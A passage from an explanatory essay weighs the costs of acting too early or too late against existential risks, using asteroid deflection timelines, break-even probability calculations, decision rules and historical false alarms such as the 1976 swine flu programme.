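# Worrying Too Early or Too Late About Existential Risk: Comparing the Costs

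## What it means to worry too early or too late

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People can warn of such a risk too early, either because the danger isn't real or because it is so far off that nobody can do much about it yet. Warnings, and governments' responses to them, can also come too late for any remedy. Both errors do harm, but people who argue about which is worse often misunderstand each other because "too early" and "too late" each cover several different situations.

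The definition includes more than extinction because people could survive and still lose most of what they could have had. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) lists examples: a war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and a climate in which Earth can support far fewer people from then on. Extinction is also too blunt a test because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the concern is early extinction. Beard and Torres (2024) show in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, that usage varies between schools of research, but they describe the underlying idea as a loss both total and irreversible.

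### What worrying consists of

Worrying about a danger can mean paying attention to it, researching how it works and what might stop it, monitoring it for signs that it is getting closer, preparing a remedy, or restricting what others may do. These steps are listed roughly from least to most burdensome. From here on, "precaution" means anything people do about a danger before it is proven, from research and monitoring to bans.

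In April 2024, NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency ran an exercise that included prices for these steps. About 95 people spent two days on a hypothetical asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting Earth in a little over fourteen years. According to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024), an impact could have affected anywhere from nobody to 20 million people. The group gave senior leaders three options: wait seven months for better telescope observations, start at once on a $200–400 million probe to fly past the asteroid, or start on an $800 million to $1 billion spacecraft that would stay alongside it and measure it properly. For another $200–300 million, that spacecraft could also push the asteroid off course, and the leaders could make that decision later. The benefit of keeping the decision open until they knew more is called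 option value.

Waiting for the telescopes is monitoring, the probes are research, and the equipment for pushing is preparation. Restriction might mean keeping people from living under the projected path. The order of cost is only rough, since an evacuation plan (preparation) is cheaper than a probe (research), but the differences in cost matter. Each precaution is worth its cost only if the probability of the danger is above a certain level, its break-even probability. This is far lower for a few months of telescope time than for a billion-dollar spacecraft. So the complaint that somebody is worrying too early is hard to judge without knowing which precaution that person wants to take.

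### Four outcomes, and the missing clock

Whatever the step, a warning can turn out in four ways.

| | People act | People do not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Harm prevented or reduced | Missed warning |
| **The danger is not real** | False alarm, with a wasted precaution | False alarm, with little spent |

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not real. A missed warning is a real danger that people did not act on in time, whether or not anyone had warned of it. A society that demands stronger evidence before it raises the alarm will have fewer false alarms but more missed warnings.

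Each of the four boxes is more complicated than its label suggests. A false alarm that everyone ignores can still do damage by making people less responsive to later warnings, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Successful prevention can make the danger look as if it had never been serious, which is called the preparedness paradox.

A larger problem is that the table ignores timing. "People act" covers both those who acted decades ahead and those who acted the week before. The table also hides premature warnings, which are warnings of a real danger given so early that little useful could yet be done. Beard and Torres give a good example. Lord Byron, who died in 1824, reportedly mused that when a comet approached, men might use steam to tear rocks loose and hurl mountains at it. The danger was real, since comets do strike planets, but nobody in Byron's day could have done anything about it.

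### Early and late are relative to lead time

Lead time is how long a precaution takes to start protecting people. A warning ten years before a disaster is early if the precaution takes two years to work, and late if it takes twenty.

A hypothetical asteroid half a kilometre across, on course for Earth, can illustrate worrying too early or too late because engineers have worked out the timings. It would devastate a region or a country but leave most of humanity alive. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that astronomers knew of no large asteroid likely to hit Earth in the next hundred years, although NASA was tracking only about 40 percent of those big enough to cause a calamity.

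The best-tested remedy is to ram the asteroid with a spacecraft, as NASA did to a harmless one in its DART mission of 2022. The blow changes the asteroid's speed by

Δv = β × m × U / M

where m and M are the masses of spacecraft and asteroid, U is the speed at which they meet, and β, usually between 1 and 10, allows for the extra kick from debris flying off. The change is tiny. By the reckoning in the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), it takes about 1 centimetre per second, or 36 metres an hour, to shift an asteroid some 15,000 kilometres over ten years, enough for a safe miss. The shift builds up with time. A push twenty years before impact therefore needs roughly half that change in speed, a push a hundred years before needs a tenth, and a push five years before needs double. For a given asteroid and a given speed of collision, the mass of spacecraft rises and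 falls in proportion.

The National Research Council estimated that designing, building and launching a mission to deflect an asteroid would take more than half a decade without an expensive crash programme, not counting the flight. In Live Science's *Will We Be Able to Deflect an Earthbound Asteroid?*, the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart allowed another 3 to 10 years for the asteroid's orbit to drift far enough to miss Earth, and called 15 years of warning a safe bet. The planetary scientist David Morrison said ten years was the bare minimum and twenty was more realistic, because it is risky to send the deflecting spacecraft before a scout has found out what the asteroid is made of.

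If astronomers find the asteroid five years before impact, the warning is late for ramming, because ordinary construction alone would use up the time. Twenty years is about right, because there is time to scout the asteroid first and then build a spacecraft to suit it. A hundred years is early. The push required is very small, but nobody can yet be sure the asteroid will hit. The National Research Council's panel expected long warnings to bring substantial uncertainty of this kind, and possibly political indecision. *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (Remy, 2019) describes simulations of 10,000 impacting asteroids. Some of them need up to twenty times less of a push than most because they pass close to a planet before they hit, but those close passes also make it hard to predict whether they will hit at all.

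It is hard to judge by common sense whether a warning is early. For the new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) gives a median warning of 1,218 days, about three years and four months, for simulated impactors more than 140 metres across. Only a tenth would give more than about eight years. The paper calls this "ample warning", which is surely true for an evacuation, but it is less than Morrison's minimum for deflection, though the smaller objects in that class would take less work to deflect than the half-kilometre one.

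Two complications apply to many risks besides asteroids. First, lead time starts with the decision to act, which may come long after the discovery. Many participants in the 2024 exercise wanted more information immediately but doubted that anyone would pay for it before the risk was clearer; one, quoted by Courthouse News, expected that "Congress will tell us to wait." If astronomers find an asteroid twenty years before impact and politicians argue about it for twelve, only eight years remain. Second, people can shorten the lead time they will need by preparing in advance. Building a nuclear deflection mission from scratch in under a year would be very hard, but the National Research Council estimated that designing and testing the critical parts beforehand could cut the delay between decision and launch perhaps a hundredfold. Work that seems premature may therefore determine whether a later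 warning comes in time.

For some dangers, the lead time needed is unknown because no remedy exists yet. Torbet (2026), in *The weird, high-stakes plan to save Earth from a world-ending asteroid*, writes that with enough time even a small push like DART's would deflect a very large asteroid, but this holds only up to a point. In Live Science's *Could scientists stop a 'planet killer' asteroid from hitting Earth?*, NASA engineer Brent Barbee estimated that deflecting an asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide would take between 565 and 1,266 ramming spacecraft, launched together. Schilling (2026), in *How to stop a killer asteroid*, considers deflection out of the question for an asteroid six miles wide, like the one that struck 66 million years ago. Whether a warning of such an asteroid was early or late would depend on how long it took to invent a remedy, which nobody can estimate.

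### Three complaints in one phrase

People who say that a worry came too early may mean that the danger was not real. The asteroid Apophis is a partial example. In 2004 and 2005 astronomers gave it an unusually high chance of a future impact, but by 2010 the chance was so low that the National Research Council saw no need to act. Judging this kind of complaint requires evidence about the danger itself, such as a more precise estimate of an asteroid's orbit.

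They may mean instead that the danger is real but far away. If an asteroid were due to hit in a century, someone could reasonably propose leaving it to people with better rockets. Whether that is sensible depends on how long the remedy takes. If it takes twenty years, people could wait eighty before building it, but they may need to start sooner on tracking the asteroid and preserving the skills that later builders will need. Some work may therefore be worth starting now even when the danger is distant.

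Saying that people worried too early can also mean that the danger was real but they did the wrong kind of work. Suppose engineers had built a ten-ton spacecraft to ram an asteroid before anyone had examined the target. According to the National Research Council's figures, it could deflect a 700-metre asteroid if the rock were dense, the collision very fast and the amount of debris thrown out large. If the rock were porous and the collision slow, it could deflect only a 180-metre one, so the engineers might have built something useless against a real threat.

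These complaints need different evidence. A critic can show that a danger is distant without showing that it is imaginary, and a defender who shows that it is real still has to show that a particular research programme will help.

### Late, and too late

"Too late" is similarly ambiguous. Sometimes delay makes prevention impossible, but more often, at first, it means prevention takes more resources. NASA's *TTX5 Mission handout*, given to participants in the 2024 exercise, shows both effects in one set of estimates. One method was to push the asteroid gently aside by firing a spacecraft's ion engines at it for years. For an asteroid of medium mass, this would take three launches in June 2026, four in July 2028 and eleven in July 2029. The planners marked it as not feasible for a start in July 2033. Delay mattered less for ramming the asteroid, which would take one or two launches in 2027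 and two in 2034, or seven rising to twelve if the asteroid proved very heavy. A single nuclear explosive would be enough for every launch date listed, the last of which was in 2033.

The same delay thus ruled out one remedy, moderately increased the number of launches another needed, and made no difference to the number needed for the last. Robert Weaver of Los Alamos National Laboratory told Aerospace America that, as a general rule, ramming works well given "decades to centuries", but only a nuclear explosion is left when the lead time is extremely short. Late action often means falling back on the option people liked least, and in this case no one has tried that option on an asteroid and it may violate international law.

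Even after failing to prevent an ordinary disaster, authorities can evacuate people, shelter them and rebuild. But the National Research Council judged that traditional disaster preparation "would become irrelevant" for an asteroid able to destroy civilization or the human species, if there were only a few years' notice.

### Judging the decision or the outcome

Suppose the leaders in the exercise had spent their billion dollars and the asteroid had missed, as it had a 28 percent chance of doing. The money would have been wasted, but spending it would still have been a defensible choice given what they knew. If they had done nothing and the asteroid had missed, they would have saved the money by making a choice that was indefensible at the time.

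Philosophers call the first standard *ex post* and the second *ex ante*. Greaves, who uses the distinction to define existential catastrophe, imagines helping somebody across the road and thereby causing a permanent dictatorship a century later, through a chain of effects no one could trace. The result would be disastrous, but it would be absurd to blame the helper. Outcomes can also be hard to judge. People living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know whether it would last, so they could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

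A fair judgment that someone worried too early or too late has to rest on what they knew at the time. Hindsight bias makes this hard, because once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was foreseeable all along. But ignorance excuses a failure to act only if finding out wasn't feasible or wasn't worth the expense, so a government that chose not to fund a worthwhile asteroid search can't excuse its inaction by saying it didn't know an asteroid was coming.

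### No learning from the first failure

Societies manage most hazards without deciding in advance when to worry. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, points out that trial and error shaped people's attitudes to dangerous animals, car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics, which they have faced many times. When an earthquake kills people in a city that underrated the risk, the loss is terrible, but the city learns from it and rewrites its building code.

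An existential catastrophe allows no such correction. After extinction, nobody is left to learn from it. In other cases, such as a permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery, survivors might understand what went wrong but be unable to act on it. People therefore have to set their level of precaution before the first catastrophe, on evidence that will look thin by the standards of earthquake engineering.

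People have some experience with asteroids. Small ones strike often enough to study, and the one that exploded over Siberia in 1908 showed what a modest-sized asteroid can do. NASA's DART mission let engineers practise deflecting an asteroid that threatened no one. It is uncertain how much of this applies to a far larger asteroid, and how much small events teach about large ones also varies between dangers. People can find out with little harm whether they are worrying too much or too little about a threat that has frequent small versions, but not about one that occurs only at full size.

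## The argument that the two errors are unequal

Nobody can learn the right level of caution from a first existential catastrophe, so people have to compare the two errors in advance. Many conclude that worrying too late is far worse. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon compared them for climate change by looking at the worst result of taking precautions and the worst result of taking none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, McKinnon called the first "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people pay for precautions that turn out to be needless, and the second "Methane Nightmare", in which the climate makes survival very difficult or impossible. McKinnon favours precaution even though nobody knows how likely the nightmare is, because it would be a much greater injustice than wasted money.

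Written out in general form, the argument runs:

1. An existential catastrophe would be a vastly larger loss than the cost of a precaution against it.
2. The probability of the catastrophe is not negligible.
3. The precaution lowers that probability.
4. The cost of the precaution is bounded, and society can recover from it.
5. So people should err on the side of acting early.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because a precaution might lower the probability of a terrible loss by so little that it would still be a waste of money. Whether to act depends on how large the loss would be, how much the precaution lowers its probability, and how much the precaution costs.

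### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts, r the share of that probability that the precaution removes, L the loss and C the cost of the precaution. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but people pay C whether or not the danger was real. Acting is therefore worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

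and the break-even probability is C/(rL).

Suppose the loss, L, counts only the 8 billion people now alive, valued at $1 million each, for a total of $8 quadrillion. Suppose also that a precaution costs $10 billion, about ten times the price of the larger spacecraft in NASA's asteroid exercise, and removes 1 percent of the risk (r). Then rL is $80 trillion, and the break-even probability is 1 in 8,000. Different assumptions about the precaution's cost and effect would give very different probabilities.

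| Cost of precaution | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 8,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 1 in 80 |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | 1.25 (impossible) |

The precaution in the last row would require a probability above 1, so it would not be justified even if the catastrophe were certain. In that case, $1 trillion would buy a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping the catastrophe, which is worth $800 billion at the value per life used here. At $10 million a life, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth, and a high enough probability would justify the precaution.

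### How well the premises hold up

Hardly anyone doubts that extinction would be a greater loss than the price of a spacecraft, but the money could be spent on something else, and that alternative may set a stricter test than $1 million a life. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save someone from dying of malaria. At that price, $10 billion would save two million people, if charities could use that much. A precaution that removes 1 percent of a risk to 8 billion people saves at least that many on average only if the danger has a probability of at least 1 in 40. The same precaution can therefore be an excellent purchase for a government that will pay $1 million to save a life, but a poor one for a philanthropist who could buy bed nets. People who rank existential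 risk above global poverty usually do so by counting future generations in L.

Evidence that the probability is not negligible is stronger for some dangers than for others. Astronomers can calculate the probability for a known asteroid, but estimates for all existential risks together are only judgments, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six by 2100. Ord's figure is over a thousand times the break-even probability of 1 in 8,000, but most precautions act on a single danger, and estimates for single dangers can be much lower. Thorstad reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the risk from biological catastrophes, with results ranging from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 per century. A break-even probability of 1 in 8,000 is well inside that range, so the choice of method would determine whether the precaution was worth buying.

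The premise that the precaution lowers the risk is often the weakest. The size of that reduction, r, is hard to estimate, and a tenfold mistake changes the break-even probability tenfold. Engineers have some basis for estimating r for ramming an asteroid, because NASA has deflected a harmless one that way, but for a danger with no known remedy, r is a guess. When a warning is premature, as Byron's about comets was, r is close to zero for every available precaution, so hardly any spending on a remedy would pass the break-even test.

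Whether the cost is bounded and recoverable depends on the precaution. Money spent on telescopes is gone, but society can absorb the loss. The cost of restrictions is harder to estimate. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, "Even abstinence has a cost", and people who give up a technology also give up any protection it would have offered against other dangers. In the worst case, the cost isn't recoverable. A worldwide ban that needed a permanent, all-powerful government to enforce it could amount to an existential catastrophe of the kind Greaves describes.

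### When the precaution is itself dangerous

Let q be the probability that the precaution causes a catastrophe as bad as the one it should prevent. The rule becomes

(pr − q) × L > C

Asteroid deflection is a possible example. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports that some of the writers most worried about existential risk, including Ord, think research into deflection technology would be a bad idea. Miners and armed forces would probably use the technology, and those uses are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

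If a danger has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a precaution removes 1 percent of it, the product pr is 1 in 100,000, which is worth $80 billion when L is $8 quadrillion. If q is 1 in 200,000, half of that benefit disappears, but the remaining $40 billion still exceeds a cost of $10 billion. If q is 1 in 50,000, the precaution does $80 billion of net expected harm, not counting its cost. Valuing each life at $10 million instead of $1 million raises that harm to $800 billion. Once q exceeds pr, a larger L strengthens the case against the precaution.

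The precaution is worthwhile if p exceeds C/(rL) + q/r. As L grows, C/(rL) approaches zero, but q/r doesn't change. If q is one in a million and r is 1 percent, the break-even probability can't fall below 1 in 10,000, however many future generations L includes. The argument from unequal errors is therefore strongest for monitoring and most research, where q is usually tiny, and weakest for precautions that create a new power or restrict everyone.

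### When nobody can give a probability

There may be no credible way to estimate p for an unprecedented danger, but the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the break-even probability. Someone who can't decide whether p is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 should still buy a precaution that breaks even at 1 in 8,000, provided q is negligible. The lack of an estimate becomes a problem when the plausible values of p fall on both sides of the break-even probability, as they do for biological catastrophes.

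Some philosophers would decide without probabilities and use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. One of McKinnon's arguments relies on it. Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, and under maximin the first option is better even if the 5 is very unlikely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable, and face realistic threats. Existential risks seem to fit these conditions well.

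But maximin has an awkward consequence when a precaution can fail. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that a chemical might save. The chemical does 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water, and the death of the lake counts as 12. Some scientists think the chemical will work, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. The worst outcome of adding the chemical is a dead lake and poisoned animals (−17), while the worst outcome of doing nothing is a dead lake (−12), so maximin favours doing nothing. The same reasoning applies to any existential risk that a precaution reduces without eliminating. The worst outcome of acting is extinction after spending resources on a precaution that failed, which is slightly worse than extinction alone. McKinnon's comparison avoids this problem only because it leaves out the possibility that people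 take precautions and the catastrophe happens anyway.

A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best choice in the same circumstances and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Adding the chemical could turn out at most 5 units worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 units worse than adding it, so the rule favours adding it. The rule also supports a precaution that may fail, as long as the loss it could prevent is large enough. Minimax regret captures the intuition behind the asymmetry better than maximin does, but because it ignores probability, it would also support precautions against very far-fetched dangers.

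### Where to set the alarm

Engineers who design alarms face the same choice between errors, which they study as signal detection. A smoke detector measures a quantity that fluctuates, and its designer picks the level at which the alarm sounds. Lowering that level means fewer missed fires but more false alarms, and only a better detector can reduce both. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell adds that people may switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, while one that isn't sensitive enough leaves too little time to respond. She concludes that setting the level requires a value judgment about the two errors.

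The break-even probability is one way to make that judgment. Suppose a danger has a probability of 1 in 100,000 before any sign of it appears. To raise that to the break-even probability of 1 in 8,000, a signal has to be about 12.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A society that acts on every signal of at least that strength is following the rule correctly, yet 7,999 in 8,000 of the alarms that only just qualify will be false. A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that people set the threshold for acting too low. False alarms can still do harm through the cry-wolf effect, which is why Paté-Cornell's model of a warning system includes the response rate.

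In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face this choice as well. No evidence fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas, quoted at length in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many people who are not having heart attacks so that it misses very few who are, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts few innocent ones. Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of their errors, as everyone else has to.

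One objection is that scientists who lean towards alarming conclusions will gradually fill the record with false ones. Some philosophers answer that more false positives are acceptable only in the science that regulators use, which aims to prevent harm, and not in ordinary research, which aims at truth. Leaning towards alarm can also distort the break-even calculation. If scientists raise their estimate of p because the stakes are high, officials who then multiply it by L will count the stakes twice. It is better to estimate p as honestly as possible and let L account for the stakes.

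Price proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights. The comparison is loose because dangers to humanity have no natural unit equivalent to a flight, and 1 in 10 million per year is a hundred times the risk of 1 in 10 million per century. But the principle also puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss a danger, and here Price's case is strong, because anyone who puts a risk at 1 in 10 million has to allow for being wrong. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for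 a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100.

A very unlikely danger can deserve serious attention but may not justify heavy spending. In the example above, if the probability is 1 in 10 million, a precaution that removes 1 percent of the risk is worth up to $8 million, which would pay for a small research group but not for a spacecraft.

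### Unlimited spending and Pascal's mugging

Critics object that with a large enough loss on one side, the argument could justify spending any amount. But the rule limits spending to p × r × L, which is $800 billion for a danger with a probability of 1 percent and a precaution that removes 1 percent of it. The test also applies separately to each further step. If the first $10 billion removes 1 percent of the risk and the next $10 billion removes only another 0.001 percent, the second payment breaks even at a probability of 1 in 8, so it isn't worth making when the probability is 1 percent.

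The objection is stronger when L has no upper limit. In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to harm more people than have ever lived if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability you give it, the stranger can name enough victims to make the expected harm outweigh the loss of your wallet. Some calculations about existential risk look similar. Thorstad discusses one by Nick Bostrom, who assumes that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives and infers that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that calculation, a project with almost no chance of working could rank above a sure way of saving thousands of people.

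Pascal's mugger is not a problem for anyone who counts only people now alive. With L fixed at $8 quadrillion, completely removing a threat with a probability of one in a quadrillion is worth at most $8. A break-even probability of 1 in 8,000 is also too large to be Pascalian. People who count future generations need another defence. They can ignore extremely small probabilities or, like Gardiner, consider only realistic threats. Both work against the mugger, but any exact cutoff is arbitrary and can give the wrong answer when many people each reduce a serious risk by less than the cutoff.

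Thorstad makes a different objection to Bostrom's calculation. He denies that the reduction in risk is small. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are spread over a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to bring the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the estimates for this century accepted by many of the people most worried about existential risk. People alive now can also do little about the risk a million centuries away.

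### Whether precaution forbids everything

Many laws and treaties contain some version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. The Rio Declaration of 1992 has a mild version, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it on.

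*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Banning genetically modified crops might protect wild plants and insects but leave more people hungry, so a regulator who had to avoid all risk could neither ban the crops nor allow them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to believe that nature is benign.

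Defenders reply that this is a caricature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall points out that the principle leads to paralysis only if the slightest risk triggers it and the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and in many historical cases, such as asbestos, the risks were far from equal. Sunstein's own position is closer to the defenders' than his attack suggests. His 2003 article accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster, and *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends precautions against worst cases when the outcome could be catastrophic. His reasons include that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large an expected loss is, and that politicians tend to delay when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant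 future.

Restricting the principle to catastrophes does not fully solve the problem. Turner and Hartzell describe the philosopher Neil Manson's objection to a version that requires precaution whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. It is always possible that a precaution will itself lead to catastrophe in the long run, so this version would both require the precaution and rule it out. In the notation above, p and q are both above zero and nobody has compared them. Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, fails in the same way, because some other god might punish people for believing on such grounds. The principle could instead require some evidence before a threat counts, but Turner and Hartzell note that if it requires too much, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

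In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel answers by adjusting the evidence required. Each version of the principle combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Steel requires consistency, meaning that a version must not recommend both for and against the same precaution, and efficiency, meaning that it must favor cheaper precautions. People choose the harm they want to avoid, then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a consistent recommendation. Suppose there is good evidence that an asteroid will hit, and only speculation that a deflection mission would start a war. A standard that admits speculation would recommend both for and against the mission, so Steel's method raises the standard until it excludes the speculation but still admits the evidence about the asteroid.

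This rules out Manson's mere possibilities, but it doesn't help when the evidence that a precaution is dangerous is as good as the evidence for the danger it addresses, as may be true of deflection technology. It is then necessary to estimate pr and q, however roughly, and see which is larger.

### If the risk stays high

Future generations can make L enormous, but only if they are likely to exist. *High risk, low reward* builds an objection on this. In its simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v, and humanity faces the same probability h of extinction in each. Anyone who brings humanity through the present century saves that century and, on average, a limited number of later ones, with a total value of v/h. At a risk of 20 percent per century, that is five centuries' worth. A precaution that removes a share r of this century's risk therefore gains

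h × r × v/h = r × v

and h cancels out. Halving the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 percent to 1 percent. A higher risk makes catastrophe more likely this century, but it also shortens the future that catastrophe would destroy. People who say that the danger is very high and that the future at stake is astronomically large are, on these assumptions, undermining their own case.

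The objection doesn't affect the original worked example, which left out future generations. The value of v is also not small. If a century of human life is worth at least the $8 quadrillion assigned to everyone now alive, removing 1 percent of this century's total risk is worth at least $80 trillion. The objection matters more to the philanthropist choosing between a precaution and bed nets. If five centuries are at stake and each counts for as much as the people now alive, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 40 to 1 in 200, whereas advocates of astronomical value would expect it to fall almost to zero.

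Thorstad shows how large the effect can be by reworking Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion programme that cuts biological risk by 1 percent. One of their methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, less than the roughly $100 that the best global health charities need. If humanity also faces a total existential risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. It rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000, if the programme reduces the risk only in this century. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme might still meet their standard for cost-effectiveness, though it would not meet a charity's.

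More optimistic assumptions about growth raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is worth half as much as the present century if each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount, and 4.5 times as much as the present century if value grows with the square of time.

The main reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilizations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the means to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. If they survive, they are much safer afterwards. Thorstad accepts that this would make precaution very valuable again if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent from then on. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries of human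 life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the value drops to 3 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, to a tenth of a century. Similarly, someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a single weekend should put great effort into surviving it, but if the same odds held every day for a year, they would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. New technology created most of the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger grows with consumption, while most people who think the risk is high blame technology itself. Governments may also underspend on safety, because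 much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

These reasons for doubt don't show that the risk will stay high. Someone who gives only a 10 percent chance to the favourable case, in which two dangerous centuries lead to lasting safety, should still value the same precaution at about 16 centuries of human life, a tenth of 160. Whether even 10 percent is reasonable depends on forecasts about the next few hundred years that nobody can yet check.

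## What precaution costs when the danger is absent or distant

Governments have acted on many mistaken warnings, and some of those actions injured or killed people. The calculations above leave out such harm because they count the cost of a needless precaution only in money, and McKinnon's phrase "Unnecessary Expenditure" also covers only money. The dangers in the cases below fell well short of extinction, but precautions against any danger could do harm in the same ways.

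### How a needless precaution does harm

The most visible costs are money and labour. By the usual estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars repairing computers before the year 2000. Spending on one danger can also take resources away from others. Overspending on the US swine flu programme of 1976 drew funds away from venereal disease control and school immunisation, according to *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977), by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress. Nobody could measure the harm, because if a child had caught measles after a school clinic lost its funding, no one would have thought to blame the swine flu programme.

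A precaution can also injure people directly. These injuries are usually far smaller than the catastrophes covered by q, so they belong with the money in C, the cost of the precaution. They are less fairly shared than the money, because all taxpayers bear a little of a government's wasted spending, while a vaccine's side effects fall entirely on a few people.

When precaution delays a useful technology, people go without its benefits. Irradiating food kills bacteria and insects and makes it keep longer. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no new uses until the early 1980s, and by then the World Health Organization had concluded that irradiated food was safe to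 eat. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. But Hansen and Tickner think the delay did consumers little harm, because better hygiene could achieve much the same result. Many shoppers also avoided irradiated food once it was legal.

Fear after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 accounts for only part of the benefit the United States lost by building fewer nuclear plants. Critics of precaution argue that this fear stopped the construction of plants and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. If so, it led to many deaths, since air pollution from coal kills many people every year. But the slump in construction began before the accident. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of the 191 plants they were planning or building in 1974, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for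 electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

Early rules can also lock in the wrong remedy. Officials write them when they know least about the danger, and agencies and budgets grow around them. In 1977 Congress required a warning on foods containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had given rats bladder cancer. Scientists later found that the mechanism probably doesn't operate in humans, but the requirement lasted until 2000. Regulators handled nitrites in bacon better. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture lowered the amount of nitrite in bacon and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the carcinogens and was still protected against botulism.

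### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Laboratories found that thirteen of the sick soldiers, one of whom died, had a swine flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. But by March, doctors had found no cases of it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

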